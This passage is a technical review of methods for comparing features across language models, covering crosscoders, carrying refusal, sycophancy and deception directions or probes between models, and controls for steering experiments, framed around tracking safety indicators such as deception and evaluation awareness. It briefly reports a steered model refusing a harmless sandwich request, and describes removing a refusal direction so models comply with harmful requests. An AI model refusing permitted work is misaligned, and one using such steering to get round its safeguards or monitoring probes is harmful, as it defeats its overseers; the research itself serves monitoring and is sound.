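β = Σ f(x) (d · y(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²).

The sums run over all texts x, y(x) is the base model's activation, and d · y(x) is its reading on the direction d. Repeating the fit on the chat model's activations gives a second β. If β is 0.09 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, the base-to-chat ratio is 0.1, and the base model contains little trace of the feature. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally present in both models.

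They repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations to find out what went wrong. A high ratio in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct points to shrinkage, while a high ratio in the reconstruction points to decoupling, because other features already represent the concept.

They applied the check to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values of fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) and sets the rest to zero. A shared concept takes up one of these places as a single feature but two if it is split into a pair of exclusive features, so training favours the single feature. Most of the features this crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed the check.

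A causal test supports the new labels. The researchers added selected chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. They tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. At the start of a response, adding the more exclusive half of these features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the less exclusive half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse.

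Many of the BatchTopK features also had clear meanings. For example, separate features responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and particular reasons for refusing a request.

With BatchTopK, the crosscoder still favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Selecting active features separately for each model produced more exclusive features but also more decoupling. The dictionary also missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of the chat model's behaviour than its features did.

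Latent scaling works only for closely related models. It tests for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which makes sense because fine-tuning leaves the coordinates mostly unchanged. For two models trained separately, the same calculation would compare unrelated directions.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to compare models from different developers, whose tokens and coordinates don't match. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features are reserved for each model and the other 90% are shared. A feature reserved for Qwen has no connection to Llama, and vice versa, so the relative decoder norm of a reserved feature is always exactly 0 or 1.

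They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the two models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat. Their token alignment worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts, and most failures involved chat text with unusual symbols. BatchTopK kept 200 features active per token. They excluded activations with more than twice the median norm, because some of Qwen's had up to ten times the median.

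The true differences between real models aren't known, so there is nothing to check results against. They therefore ran a synthetic test first. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions, and put 51 of them only in model A and another 51 only in model B. They gave model B different coordinates by applying a random linear transformation and a small shift. A crosscoder feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine between their directions exceeded 0.8.

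The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably usual for real models. All three learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated version.

It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. The researchers consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, since investigators can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature they never see. That is reasonable for an audit but less helpful for tracking a trend, where each false positive adds to the count.

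### Testing whether a feature is really exclusive

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder:

1. Fit a linear map between the two models' activations.
2. Carry the feature's direction from its own model to the other.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction, using three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and 11 strengths, including zero.
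4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 therefore means the feature's effect did not transfer. The researchers scored only features that were active, interpretable and clearly effective in their own model. Exclusive features from the dedicated crosscoder clustered at 5, while many from the standard crosscoder scored 1. Scores for shared features were almost the same in both crosscoders.

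The comparison between crosscoders is more convincing than the individual scores, because a poor map between the models also gives a feature the maximum score of 5. Features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the Django web framework all scored 5, and it is hard to believe that only one of these models represents them. In one published example, a feature for floating islands made Llama write about island resorts, but after being mapped to Qwen, it made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

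Qwen drifted into similar repetition in two of the other four examples, which involved quite different features. The paper's formula may explain this, because it adds the map's constant to every transferred direction, although the constant should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, every feature gets the same unwanted offset. Steering too strongly could also cause the repetition. Either way, a score of 5 does not establish that the other model lacks the concept.

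### What the comparison found

The strongest findings concern political content. Adding Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it made the model answer more truthfully. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, the CCP alignment and American exceptionalism features each had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

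A second comparison paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for CCP alignment. GPT-OSS had one feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the copyright feature made the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted text. The researchers had not expected the copyright feature, so the method can reveal differences that nobody was looking for.

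It finds some features more reliably than others. The researchers trained the 5% version with three random seeds and found the broad CCP feature each time. The features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending appeared in two of the three runs. The standard crosscoder found only a broad feature for authoritarian regimes, and it ranked 1,897 other features as more exclusive to Qwen than that one.

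The results are much less clear for other safety concepts. The crosscoder reserved 6,553 features for each model, and Claude flagged those that seemed relevant to safety or ideology. The table shows part of the result.

| Category | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Hacking | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Psychological manipulation | 7 | 7 |
| All flagged features | 251 | 351 |

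These counts don't establish that Llama has three times as many distinctive features for sexual content. Both reserved sets contained similar features for hacking, violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training, and both models refused the corresponding requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour differently. I would add a simpler possibility, that training fills the reserved entries with whatever reduces the error, even if a model has far fewer than 6,553 exclusive concepts. The researchers chose the size of each set beforehand, so it isn't evidence of how much the models differ.

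### Translating a sycophancy vector

The shared features also offer a way to translate a steering vector from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a vector for sycophancy that other methods had found in Llama. They selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine with it, and built a vector for Qwen from the same features:

v_Qwen = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(Qwen) / Σ wᵢ,

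where wᵢ is each feature's cosine with the Llama vector. They then rescaled the result to the original length.

When steered with it, Qwen flattered and agreed with the user much as Llama did. Vectors for evil and hallucination also transferred. With the hallucination vector, for example, both models invented Nobel Prize winners.

This is good evidence that the shared features connect related concepts in the two models, but weaker evidence that the translated vector means exactly the same thing. The best single feature had a cosine of only 0.38 with the sycophancy vector, and the other nine lay between 0.22 and 0.26. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would account for about 62% of the vector's squared length, and the rest would be lost. The ten also included features for marketing text and business letters, which could change Qwen's style without making it more sycophantic. The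 evidence consists of example responses, with no measured rate of sycophancy.

### A mixture-of-experts model against a dense one

Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small models. Both had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and English stories. The final crosscoder combined BatchTopK with designated shared features and explained about 87% of the variance in the third layer's activations.

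It labelled 910 features as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 as shared. The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. The claim that it learns fewer depends on the cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, because the relative norms did not form three separate groups as they had for Claude. A difference in activation scale between the models could also move features across these cutoffs. The claim that the features are more specialised fits poorly with the finding that features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, frequent firing can mean that one feature combines several concepts.

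The designated shared features are also a problem because they must have the same direction in both models, which were trained separately. This may be why Chaudhari and colleagues got poor reconstructions with the recommended sparsity penalty for shared features, 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. They had to raise it to about 0.7 times.

### Following features through training

Snapshots of one model are an easier case. *Crosscoding Through Time* trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of snapshots from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters, to find out when the models learned grammatical rules such as subject–verb agreement. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features.

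They replaced the relative decoder norm with a measure of what each feature does. For a sentence with one correct and one incorrect continuation, let

m = log p(incorrect) − log p(correct).

A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when one removes the feature. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose correctly. The relative indirect effect for snapshot c is then

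|IE_c| / Σ |IE|,

where the sum runs over all the snapshots. If removing a feature raises m by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three snapshots, its relative indirect effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients, which is faster than removing every feature in turn.

In Pythia, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had values of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. At the same points, a feature for prepositions had values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Many early features responded to particular word fragments, while later ones responded to grammatical categories. The features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, so two snapshots with the same accuracy can rely on different features.

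This measure is better suited to safety than the decoder norm, because it ignores features that have no effect on the behaviour being studied. But it shows only how the effect divides between snapshots. Effects of 0.1 and 0.3 give the same values as effects of 1 and 3, so researchers should report the absolute effects too. The measure also discards the sign, so a feature that helps at one snapshot and does equal harm at another looks perfectly shared. Finally, unlike grammar tests, deception and evaluation awareness seldom have a single correct next token.

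### From pairs of models to a trend

Most crosscoder studies compare two models, but testing a claim about scale requires a longer series. Suppose a developer has six models of increasing size and trains a crosscoder on each neighbouring pair. Following one feature through the resulting five dictionaries requires four matches. In the favourable GPT-2 results from the previous section, features reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time. If each match succeeded independently at that rate, only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of features could be followed through the whole series. The true figure would probably be higher for common features and lower for rare ones.

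Training one dictionary on all six models removes the need for matching, but it strengthens the bias towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.2 in each of the six models reduces the total error by 1.2, so training would favor it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the largest model alone. The method would therefore be most likely to miss concepts that appear only in the largest model, which are the ones a safety team would most want to find. Adding a seventh model would also require retraining the dictionary.

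Some studies have used more than two models. The three-snapshot crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* gave results consistent with the pairwise ones, but took about twice the computing time (12 hours instead of 6 on one GPU). Ognev and colleagues' joint dictionary covered four models of similar size. Neither study tests models that differ greatly in size.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer in 2024 by training one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each feature had 30 directions, one for each layer. They looked for groups of layers in which the same features tended to have long directions. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers split by model size, with those of the smallest model in one group and those of the two larger models in another. They suggest that new kinds of representation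 emerge in the middle layers as models get larger.

That result is very preliminary. The researchers set the number of groups to four and did not examine which features caused the split. If it holds, it is a reason for caution about the two-model studies, nearly all of which used middle layers. Llama and Qwen were also close in size, at about 8 billion parameters each. GPT-OSS has more parameters than the DeepSeek model but a narrower residual stream (2,880 dimensions against 4,096), so that pair doesn't isolate the effect of scale either. With a larger gap in size, the bigger model may split a concept into narrower features, which could look exclusive to it even though both models represent the broader concept.

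Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a joint dictionary only to find a candidate concept. They can look for a feature that is shared across the series and reappears when the dictionary is retrained with several seeds, then build labelled examples from the texts that activate it. They can then train a probe in each model on those examples to get a separate reading for each model.

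## Carrying a direction or probe from one model into another

Researchers can find a direction in a source model and use a map to carry it into a target model, rather than training a probe in every model.

### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and record an activation from each at the same place in the text, often the last token.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
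3. Send the source direction through the map.
4. Apply the result in the target, either by reading activations along it or by adding it to them.

For step 2, put the source's activations in a table X and the target's in a table Y, with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's mean. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

which gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

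where I is the identity matrix. The second term penalises large entries in W. Without it, a map fitted on fewer prompts than the source has dimensions could match those prompts perfectly and fail on new ones. A steering direction d in the source becomes dW in the target.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) explains why a linear map might be enough to carry a direction between models. They suppose that models with the same tokenizer and training data draw on one shared set of features, and that each model stores a compressed linear copy of it. If both models activate the same features equally strongly, a linear map can convert one copy into the other. In one of their examples, a direction for dogs carried from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B write about dogs. Their assumption is least likely to hold for a concept that only the larger model has learned.

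*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the calculation for carrying over a probe, which differs from the one for a steering direction. A steering direction is a step from one activation to another, so the source-to-target map can be applied to it. Using a probe in the target requires a map fitted in the reverse direction, which translates the target's activations into the source's space, where the probe's weights are applied.

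Suppose model B's first coordinate is always twice model A's and their second coordinates are equal. The direction (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) adds A's two coordinates, so to give the same score in B, its weights must become (0.5, 1). Applying the rule for directions to the probe would instead give (2, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.8 with the correct weights. In real models the error can be much larger. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for directions to carry probes into Gemma-3-12B, the probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe. With the correct rule, they kept 86 to 91%.

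The usual measure of success is recovery, the share of the native direction's effect that the carried direction reproduces:

recovery = (E_carried − E_none) / (E_native − E_none).

Here E is a measured outcome, such as the share of requests a model refuses. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests without intervention, 100% with its native refusal direction and 56% with one carried over from another model. Recovery is then (56 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 0.54.

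### Small and large models of one family

Chen and colleagues trained the upward and downward maps together on ordinary web text, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. To test a map, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and ran the second model's later layers on the result. The table shows the next-token prediction loss, and the percentages compare it with the second model's own loss.

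| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small model starts, large finishes | Large model starts, small finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

When GPT-2 small starts the computation and GPT-2 medium finishes it from the mapped activations, the combination predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone, so the map loses little of the information GPT-2 small uses to predict. The map from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one is much worse. It raises the loss from 2.36 to 3.28, which reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about 40% of its former value. But these figures describe whole activations, and a map's overall quality doesn't determine whether it preserves a particular direction.

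Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAE dictionaries from a small model to a large one. They mapped the large model's activation down into the small model's space, applied the small model's SAE, and mapped the reconstruction back up. These steps can be combined into a new SAE for the large model, but it works poorly at first. The Gemma SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42% after the transfer, partly because the transferred features can span no more dimensions than the small model has.

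The carried dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. An SAE for Pythia-160M that started from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one started from random weights. This saving accounts for the computation spent on the map but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Starting this way is attractive for comparing models because every feature begins with a known counterpart. But it has the same drawback as Gemma Scope's shared seed, since some of the final agreement would come from the starting weights.

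In GPT-2, structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly. Features for deception and test recognition are presumably semantic, so an average over all features is a poor guide to whether they will transfer.

Probes also transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues built probes from a few SAE features in Pythia-70M and used them in Pythia-160M on eight classification datasets. Without retraining, most did much better than chance, but those for computer code and for human languages did not. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features made them almost as good as probes built in Pythia-160M. The features therefore still contained the information, but the old weights and threshold no longer suited the new model.

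The steering experiment transferred directions for response languages from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and counted how many of 163 responses were in the intended language.

| Language | Native direction in 9B | Carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

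Recovery can be misleadingly high when the native direction has little effect, as it does for French and Portuguese. In the 9B model, about 1% of responses were in French without steering, 9% with the native French direction, and 69% with the transferred one. Recovery is therefore (69 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 850%, because the native effect in the denominator is so small. Researchers should report the native effect alongside recovery and leave out targets where it is weak.

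Languages more common in the web text tended to transfer better. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred poorly, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because their maps were never trained on the special markers that chat models place around each turn. Both patterns suggest that a map works only for the kind of text used to fit it.

### Eleven models, 110 pairs and three tools

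Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this by varying the prompts used to fit the map. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- **A refusal direction.** This is the mean activation on 128 harmful requests minus the mean on 128 harmless ones.
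- **A correctness direction.** For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the right one, then averaged the differences. The direction chooses between answers on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.
- **A sentiment probe.** It comes from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

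To test refusal, the researchers added the direction to the target model's activations and counted how many of 64 harmless requests it refused. Models rarely refuse such requests without the added direction, so an increase in refusals is easy to see. For each target, the researchers used the lowest strength at which its native direction made it refuse at least half of the requests. They excluded Mistral-7B as a refusal target because it seldom refused even harmful requests.

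The table shows average recovery for refusal and correctness. For sentiment, it shows accuracy, which averaged 89.5% for the native probes. The task prompts are unlabelled examples of the text each tool works on. For refusal, these are 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
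| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| No map (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

A negative value means that the direction chose answers less accurately than the model's own probabilities did.

For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions used to fit the map raised average recovery from 54% to 102%. In one example, the researchers carried a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked Llama to name three jobs in computer programming. Llama answered as usual when the map was fitted on ordinary questions alone, but when the fit included the extra requests, it refused in the same words as under its native direction.

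The 102% figure applies to one strength per target. The researchers also calculated carried directions from activations rescaled to length 1, which slightly changes how the effect grows with strength. The figure therefore doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95% with the task prompts and 67% without them.

Targets also varied widely around the 54% average, from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. Results were much more consistent with the extra requests. Of 500 runs with 16 requests of each kind, 97% recovered at least 80%, though the weakest recovered 44%.

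Model size and family made little difference to how well the refusal direction transferred once the map included task prompts. Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B with a recovery of 101%, and the reverse gave 96%. This is encouraging for tracking one indicator from small models to large ones. On ARC, however, larger sources transferred the correctness direction better. Sources with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more on average, while the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. A team that defines its indicator in the smallest model of a series may therefore transfer a poor version to all the others.

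Removing the refusal direction, so that models comply with harmful requests, was harder to reproduce. Adding task prompts raised recovery only from 71% to 82%. The researchers had estimated the direction at one layer but removed it from every layer. When they instead carried over separate directions for each layer, these recovered 101% of the effect of the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

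### Coverage

Recovery on ARC was only 16%, even though the ordinary prompts used to fit the map included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained questions alone, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, so the map was fitted on the right topic but the wrong kind of activation.

Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. Take the principal directions of the source's activations on the fitting prompts, and let sᵢ be the sum of squared readings along direction i. Ridge regression keeps a share sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ) of whatever lies along that direction. It keeps almost everything where the prompts vary a lot, half where sᵢ equals λ, and nothing where they don't vary. If the source direction has components aᵢ, the coverage score is

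c = √( Σ aᵢ² (sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ))² ) / √( Σ aᵢ² ),

the share of the direction's length that remains. Calculating it requires no labels from the target.

They then prove a limit on the error. Suppose the two models' activations are related by a linear function A plus random noise, both on the fitting prompts and on the prompts that define the direction. On average over the noise, the angle θ between the carried and native directions satisfies

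sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²).

The pair factor κ is the largest factor by which A stretches any direction, divided by the factor by which A stretches this one. It is 1 if A stretches no direction more than this one, and greater than 1 otherwise.

For example, suppose a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.8 within the well-covered directions and 0.6 outside them. If the map keeps the covered part and loses the rest, c = 0.8 and √(1 − c²) = 0.6. With κ = 1, the error is at most 37 degrees. If A is a rotation, the error equals this limit, because the native direction corresponds to (0.8, 0.6) and the carried one to (0.8, 0). With κ = 1.5, the limit rises to 64 degrees, and above about 1.67 the bound no longer restricts the error.

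The next table applies the formula to the average coverage scores for refusal.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Coverage | Largest error if κ = 1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 0.46 | 63° | 2% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 28° | 54% |
| Plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 0.97 | 14° | 102% |
| Plus 256 of each | 0.995 | 6° | 102% |

An error of 28 degrees would leave 88% of the push along the native direction, so a recovery of only 54% is surprising. Either κ is usually well above 1, or refusal drops sharply when the push weakens slightly. The limit is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for predicting recovery.

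Across more than 16,000 runs, the score predicted recovery fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for refusal and both correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Most of this correlation comes from differences between sets of fitting prompts. When the researchers held the prompts fixed and compared pairs of models on refusal, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). A high score therefore shows that the prompts are adequate, but not that two particular models correspond.

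To choose a source model, Armstrong and colleagues suggest replacing the target's activations with mapped ones on ordinary prompts and measuring how much the target's predictions change. A smaller change tends to indicate a better source. Choosing the source with the smallest change for each target raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67% without any task prompts, while the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

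Coverage also explains the group's earlier finding that maps fail outside the subject they were trained on. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predicting the average and negative for anything worse. Maps fitted on one subject scored 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine scored 0.47, but a map fitted on eight scored −0.62 on the ninth. A good fit on general text therefore doesn't show that a map will work on prompts about deception.

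### When carrying saves labels

A team that has harmful and harmless requests for improving the map could instead use them to build a refusal direction directly in the target. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two options using four of their five random seeds. When they worked without labels, they took the direction along which the target's activations varied most.

| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
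|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |

Carrying a refusal direction between models doesn't save any labelling, because a native direction only needs requests sorted into harmful and harmless. The researchers argue that carrying is valuable as evidence that the two models have corresponding mechanisms. Carrying does save labelling for correctness, where the carried ARC direction performed about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. It also helped with sentiment when data was scarce. A probe carried using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

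I think the evidence that the models correspond is weaker than a recovery of 102% suggests. When the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless requests, the regression is fitted to match the difference between them in the source to the difference in the target. The source only has to distinguish the two kinds of request, even if it doesn't use the distinction to refuse. Mistral-7B, one of the sources, refused just 9% of harmful requests, yet no run with 256 requests of each kind recovered less than 67%. The 54% recovery from the map fitted on ordinary questions is better evidence of correspondence, because its fitting prompts included no harmful requests.

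### A common definition without a common scale

Carrying a direction or probe from one source model into several targets gives their indicators a common definition, since they all come from the same labelled examples, but it doesn't put their readings on a common scale. A carried probe nominally gives scores in the source model's units, but ridge regression shrinks them by an amount that depends on the map. Suppose two targets are equally aware of being tested, and the scores for tests and ordinary prompts should differ by 4 units in both. If one map keeps 90% of that gap and the other keeps 50%, the measured gaps will be 3.6 and 2 units, and the second target will seem to distinguish tests from ordinary prompts much less than the first.

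AUROC doesn't depend on units, but errors in the map still lower it. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral text. The carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. At 85%, a carried probe would score only 0.89 where the target's own probe scores 0.96. If maps fit large models less well than small ones, an indicator carried through a series of models would appear to decline with size.

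Steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect when carried into another model, and did worse than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the loss may come from the maps between models, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on texts about the two concepts. The comparison also favours probes, because AUROC barely falls when a nearly perfect probe gets somewhat worse. On a measure without this problem, probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and did better than steering directions in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

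Steering strengths are also hard to compare across models. In the models Sadeghi and Becker studied, the typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. *VERS* (2026) transferred a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger ones, up to 235 billion parameters. The direction reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested, but the researchers had to tune its strength separately for each model.

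Other methods avoid fitting a map. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe unchanged to models derived from it, which is possible because they have the same width. For unrelated models, researchers can describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, so a probe can use the same set of features in every model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used this approach to transfer a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The transferred probe scored an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was close to chance, but the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was little signal for any probe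 to detect.

*Rift* (2026) applied similar codes to deception in Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Probes trained on one family and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933, the most direct evidence here that a safety indicator can transfer between model families. However, the researchers first standardised the codes separately in each model, which removes differences in average level and spread. A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.000 on lies in four other languages. Scores that high can mean that the probe detects something easier to detect than deception, such as traces of how the researchers elicited the lies.

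Armstrong and colleagues tested only linear directions and a linear probe, not SAE features or circuits, which they think may need other kinds of map. They also did not test tools for deception or evaluation awareness. Coverage also requires knowing what text an indicator works on. For refusal, that text is harmful and harmless requests, which are easy to collect. For evaluation awareness, a team would need prompts that the source and target models both treat as tests and others that both treat as ordinary use, and it may not know in advance which prompts qualify.

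## Testing whether a carried direction means the same thing

A carried direction can change the target's behaviour without representing the same concept there. One reason is that steering a model strongly enough in any direction disturbs it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model along a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. An effect of that size from a carried direction would not be evidence that the direction kept its meaning.

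The map can also produce a working direction in the target model when the source model lacks the matching concept. This may have happened when Mistral-7B, which rarely refuses, supplied a working refusal direction. Suppose the source has no concept of harm, only a coordinate for violent words, which is 1 on the harmful requests used to fit the map and −1 on the harmless ones. In the target, a refusal coordinate is 3 on the same harmful requests and −3 on the harmless ones. Regression fits a map that multiplies the source coordinate by 3, so the source's direction for violent words becomes the target's direction for refusal.

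Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, suspected something similar in small image networks. When they connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another, the combined network could still reach high accuracy. They suggested that the learned connection produced representations that differed from those the second network normally receives but led to similar results.

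### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Add a random direction of the same length | Any push of that size has the effect |
| Orthogonal direction | Add a direction at right angles to the carried one | The same, without any chance overlap |
| Shuffled labels | Build a direction from the same examples with their labels mixed up | The examples cause the effect, whatever the concept |
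| Equal disruption | Set strengths so that all directions change predictions on unrelated text equally | The carried direction disturbs the model more |
| Mapped-random direction | Send a random source direction through the same map | The map turns any direction into the expected behaviour |
| Rotation-only map | Fit a map that cannot stretch the space | The map amplifies a faint trace |
| Held-out categories | Fit the map without some kinds of prompt, then test on those | The map works only on what it was fitted to |
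| Coherence check | Read the output and test unrelated abilities | The output is broken |

In a wide model, a random direction is already almost orthogonal to the carried one, so an orthogonal control adds little to a random one. The carried direction can easily outperform both, because a random direction points mostly where real activations hardly vary. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared directions of equal length within single models. In Llama, the direction for the intended task had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended direction had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.61 and 0.67.

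The same problem can affect carried directions. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) carried directions associated with unsafe tool use into models of up to 70 billion parameters. Random directions changed the rate of unsafe tool use by at most 1.63 percentage points. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the carried direction changed it by 27.5 points, but a direction built from shuffled labels changed it by 46.5. A team that ran only the random control would have concluded that the carried direction was specific. The shuffled direction may have had such a large effect because it is still a combination of real activations, so it points where they vary a lot.

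Directions can pass stricter controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested native directions at 109 settings and found an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour. The gain was near zero for random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated text as much as the native ones did. Sadeghi and Becker also held disruption equal when they steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the native directions raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction. Directions carried from another model achieved 30 to 79% of the native effect.

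*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a reversal test. A direction for Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the direction for Tokyo should do the opposite, and random directions should do neither. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce that pattern.

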